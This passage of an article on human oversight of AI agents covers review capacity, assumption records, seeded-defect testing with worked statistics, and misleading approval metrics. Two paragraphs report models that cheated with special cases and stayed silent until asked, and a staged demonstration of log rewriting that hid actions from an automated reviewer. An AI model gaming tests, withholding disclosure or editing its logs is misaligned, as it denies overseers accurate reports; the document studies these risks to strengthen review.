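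Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends this approach for people's work as well as for equipment. Since 2003, it has advised sites with major hazards to assess organizational changes, such as cuts in staff or supervision, before making them. But nobody seems to have studied the approach for AI agents. The main risk is that the procedure becomes another form that people sign without reading.

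### Protect time for review

Teams usually schedule time for the work but not for reviewing it. A team could instead reserve hours for review and limit how many of an agent's changes can await review at once. When the limit is reached, the agent stops producing new changes. Managers can then see the delay, and reviewers don't have to read faster to keep up.

The evidence for this is indirect. Jarmak cites a 2024 study of pathologists in which time pressure made errors from relying on AI more severe, though not more frequent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that an approval system for a coding agent was safest when it sent only some actions to a person, because each request tired the reviewer and made later approvals less careful.

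### Give reviewers something they can challenge

A reviewer can question an agent's assumptions only if the record shows them. Cheong and colleagues suggest that each pull request list every choice the task did not specify. They also recommend recording which agent and configuration produced a change and who approved it. They based these suggestions on philosophical arguments and have not tested them with teams.

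Ghosh's experiment provides some evidence that asking for such a list is worthwhile. Ghosh asked for a final report after each of 55 cases in which a model had cheated, and every report disclosed the special case. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had disclosed nothing in 52 of 52 cases. Asking takes almost no effort, so any team can do it. However, these models had deliberately written a special case, whereas an agent that overlooked an ambiguity, as in the pressure alarm example, may have nothing to report.

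For this reason, a record should include the values an agent used even where it had no doubts. For the bracket described earlier, part of it might look like this:

| Choice | What the agent used | Source | A quick way to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads | Pump only, 1.5 kN | The request | Ask the plant what else the bracket will carry |
| Supports | Fully fixed to the wall | Agent's assumption | Look at the bolts on the drawing |
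| Yield strength | 250 MPa | Typical value for mild steel | Compare it with the supplier's certificate |
| Stress peak | Disregarded one at the inside corner | Agent's judgement | View the stress plot with the peak included |

The last column matters most. Jarmak cites five experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that people rely less blindly on AI when its answers are easy to verify. A link to the drawing would therefore be more useful than a long explanation of why the supports are fixed.

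The details the reviewer sees should also come from a source other than the agent where possible. In Holloran's example of a refund request, the agent may explain that a customer's item arrived damaged, which sounds reasonable. If ordinary software looks up the order and displays "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", the reviewer can see the error at once.

For the same reason, the log of the agent's actions should be kept where the agent can't edit it. In a staged demonstration, Ghosh showed that rewriting a log in the agent's workspace could hide two actions from a simple automated reviewer, but a signed copy stored elsewhere still showed them. The real agent never altered its log in 40 trial runs, so this precaution may guard against a rare problem.

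Reviewers may also need prompting to use the record. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment with 199 people in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues made participants think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by having them give their own answer first. This reduced overreliance, but participants liked the most effective versions least. An engineering form could replace "Have you reviewed this?" with "Which load did you consider that is not on the list?" A reviewer could still write nonsense, but that takes more effort than ticking a box.

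### How to test a checkpoint

A team can test whether its checkpoint works by measuring each of the three factors in the earlier formula.

| Factor | How to measure it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that reach the reviewer | Compare the log of completed actions with the log of approvals | Decisions inside a long run may appear in neither log |
| Share noticed | Seed defects and count how many the reviewer reports | The seeds may be easier or harder to find than real errors |
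| Share acted on | Follow each serious finding to the final product | Reviewers may not bother to report problems that managers usually overrule |

Suppose a software team made 400 changes in three months that should have had a human review, and the logs show that 340 of them, or 85 percent, had one before release. That percentage is only an estimate of the share of errors that reached a reviewer, because the 60 changes that skipped review may have been riskier than the rest.

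Over the same period, the team planted 60 defects in work awaiting review, and reviewers found 12 of them, or 20 percent. With so few defects, chance has a large effect. A standard way to show this is the Wilson interval, which for a share p of n defects is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.20 and n = 60, it runs from about 12 percent to 32 percent.

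Finally, the team followed up 30 serious findings from ordinary reviews and found that 27 had led to a correction, or 90 percent. The estimated share of serious errors that the review stops is

0.85 × 0.20 × 0.90 ≈ 0.15

Using 12 and 32 percent for the detection rate gives a range of about 9 to 24 percent. The true uncertainty is wider because the other two factors are also estimates. If a few reviewers handled most of the seeds, the results reflect those reviewers more than the team.

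The result is useful because even the top of the range means that the review misses most serious errors. Showing that a remedy worked would be harder. If reviewers found 20 of 60 seeds after the team protected their time, the detection rate would have risen from 20 to 33 percent, but a rise that large could still be chance. The team would need about 170 seeds in each round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true improvement of that size. Smaller tests are even less precise. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an automated audit found 10 of 12 planted defects, with a 95 percent interval of 55 to 95 percent.

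Seeding can also give a rough idea of how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 20 percent of the seeds and eight real serious errors, there were probably about 40 real serious errors (8 / 0.20), and the reviewers missed about 32. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones.

Careful people often miss planted errors, so a detection rate of 20 percent is less alarming than it may sound. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which scientists reviewing a manuscript found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses researchers had inserted. Training the reviewers helped little.

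### Choosing defects and including clean work

Good seeds resemble the errors that the work produces. A team can take them from its own past mistakes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a systematic way to do this for software, by taking a bug that people later confirmed and tracing it back to the change that introduced it. Seeds for an agent's work should include slips in the code or arithmetic, and also wrong assumptions and missing cases, which polished work tends to hide.

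The test also needs to include work without planted defects, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports putting 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes through a set of checks, which stopped 64 of the defects. But among the AI models tried as the final reviewer, those that found the most defects also wrongly rejected the most clean changes.

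They also checked the reasons for each rejection. Their chosen AI reviewer rejected 46 defects and had identified the planted problem in 44 of them. A test of human reviewers should check reasons too, since someone can send a calculation back over its formatting without noticing that a load is missing.

### Is it safe and fair to plant errors?

A planted error can become a real one if nobody removes it. The team should keep a list of all planted errors, block the affected work from release automatically, and have someone other than the reviewer confirm that each error is gone. For structural drawings or safety systems, it is better to put errors only in copies that can't reach a construction site or a live plant. Airport security avoids the risk with software that adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. A miss does no harm because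 the bag contains no weapon. Anthropic's test of permission prompts was safe for a similar reason, since the dangerous command never ran.

Reviewers should know that their employer plants errors, though not when. Keeping the whole programme secret can destroy trust. In 2021, the maintainers of the Linux kernel learned that researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them deliberately flawed changes. The researchers said they had prevented the flaws from being merged, but the maintainers objected to being experimented on and banned contributions from the university. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper.

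A company should also avoid using the results to punish individuals. With sixty seeds and ten reviewers, each reviewer gets only six, which is far too few to judge anyone. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may also hunt for seeds and neglect other problems, or warn each other about the seeds they find.

Reviewers who know that errors are being seeded may read more carefully, which would raise the measured detection rate. Seeding also makes errors less rare, which tends to raise the rate too. Seeding five errors a week among 200 changes would limit this second effect, and it would take 12 weeks to reach 60 seeded errors. The measured rate is still more likely to overstate how well reviewers normally catch errors than to understate it.

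### Why approval rates and review times mislead

Companies often measure approval rates and review times because their software already records both. An approval rate is of little use unless the company also knows how many requests deserved refusal, as the earlier comparison of a perfect and a careless reviewer showed. It can also hide corrections. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every one of an agent's database queries, but only after correcting the time period or the customer it covers. The approval rate is 100 percent, even though the agent would have made serious errors without these corrections.

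Review time has similar problems. Software may count the time a request waited in a queue or sat open while the reviewer was at lunch. An expert may need only two minutes to reject a bad plan, while an hour may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can leave the page open until it passes. A very short time is more informative, since nobody can properly read an 80-page analysis in three minutes.

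Asking reviewers how confident they feel is no better. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a particular problem.

Approval rates and review times are still useful alongside a detection rate. If approvals rise and review times fall while reviewers find as many seeded errors as before, the reviewers have probably become more efficient. If the detection rate falls too, they are probably paying less attention.

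### Can software detect habituation from reviewers' comments?

Seeding takes effort, so a program that could recognize a tired reviewer from their comments would be useful. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) describes an attempt to build one. The attempt used 400 people's reviews of agents' pull requests, the same reviews analysed in the earlier study of habituation.

The researchers first tried simple measures, such as vocabulary variety and how often comments mentioned specific parts of the code. None declined clearly as reviewers gained experience. They then used a language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small program compared each group of five comments with the same reviewer's earliest comments and predicted whether the group came from the first or second half of that reviewer's comments.

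It achieved an F1 score of 0.74. F1 combines precision (the share of "late" guesses that were right) with recall (the share of late groups that the program found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.88 / (0.64 + 0.88) ≈ 0.74

This result is weaker than it sounds, because about 55 percent of the groups were late, so a program that always answered "late" would have a precision of 0.55, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.71. Out of 100 groups, the detector would correctly label about 49 of the 55 late ones but wrongly label about 28 of the 45 early ones as late. The average of its accuracy on late groups and its accuracy on early groups was only a little over 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

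The detector learned to tell later comments from earlier ones, not to recognize habituation itself. A reviewer's comments can also change because the reviewer has moved to another part of the project or has learned what the agent usually gets wrong. The study did not measure whether anyone missed more defects.

There is also little sign that comments could give an early warning, since approval rates tended to change before the comments became more or less specific. Yu, Liu and Zhang suggest that a company could still monitor habituation by tracking shifts in a reviewer's comments. For now, it would be safer to treat such a shift as a reason to run a seeded test than as evidence that the reviewer has stopped paying attention.
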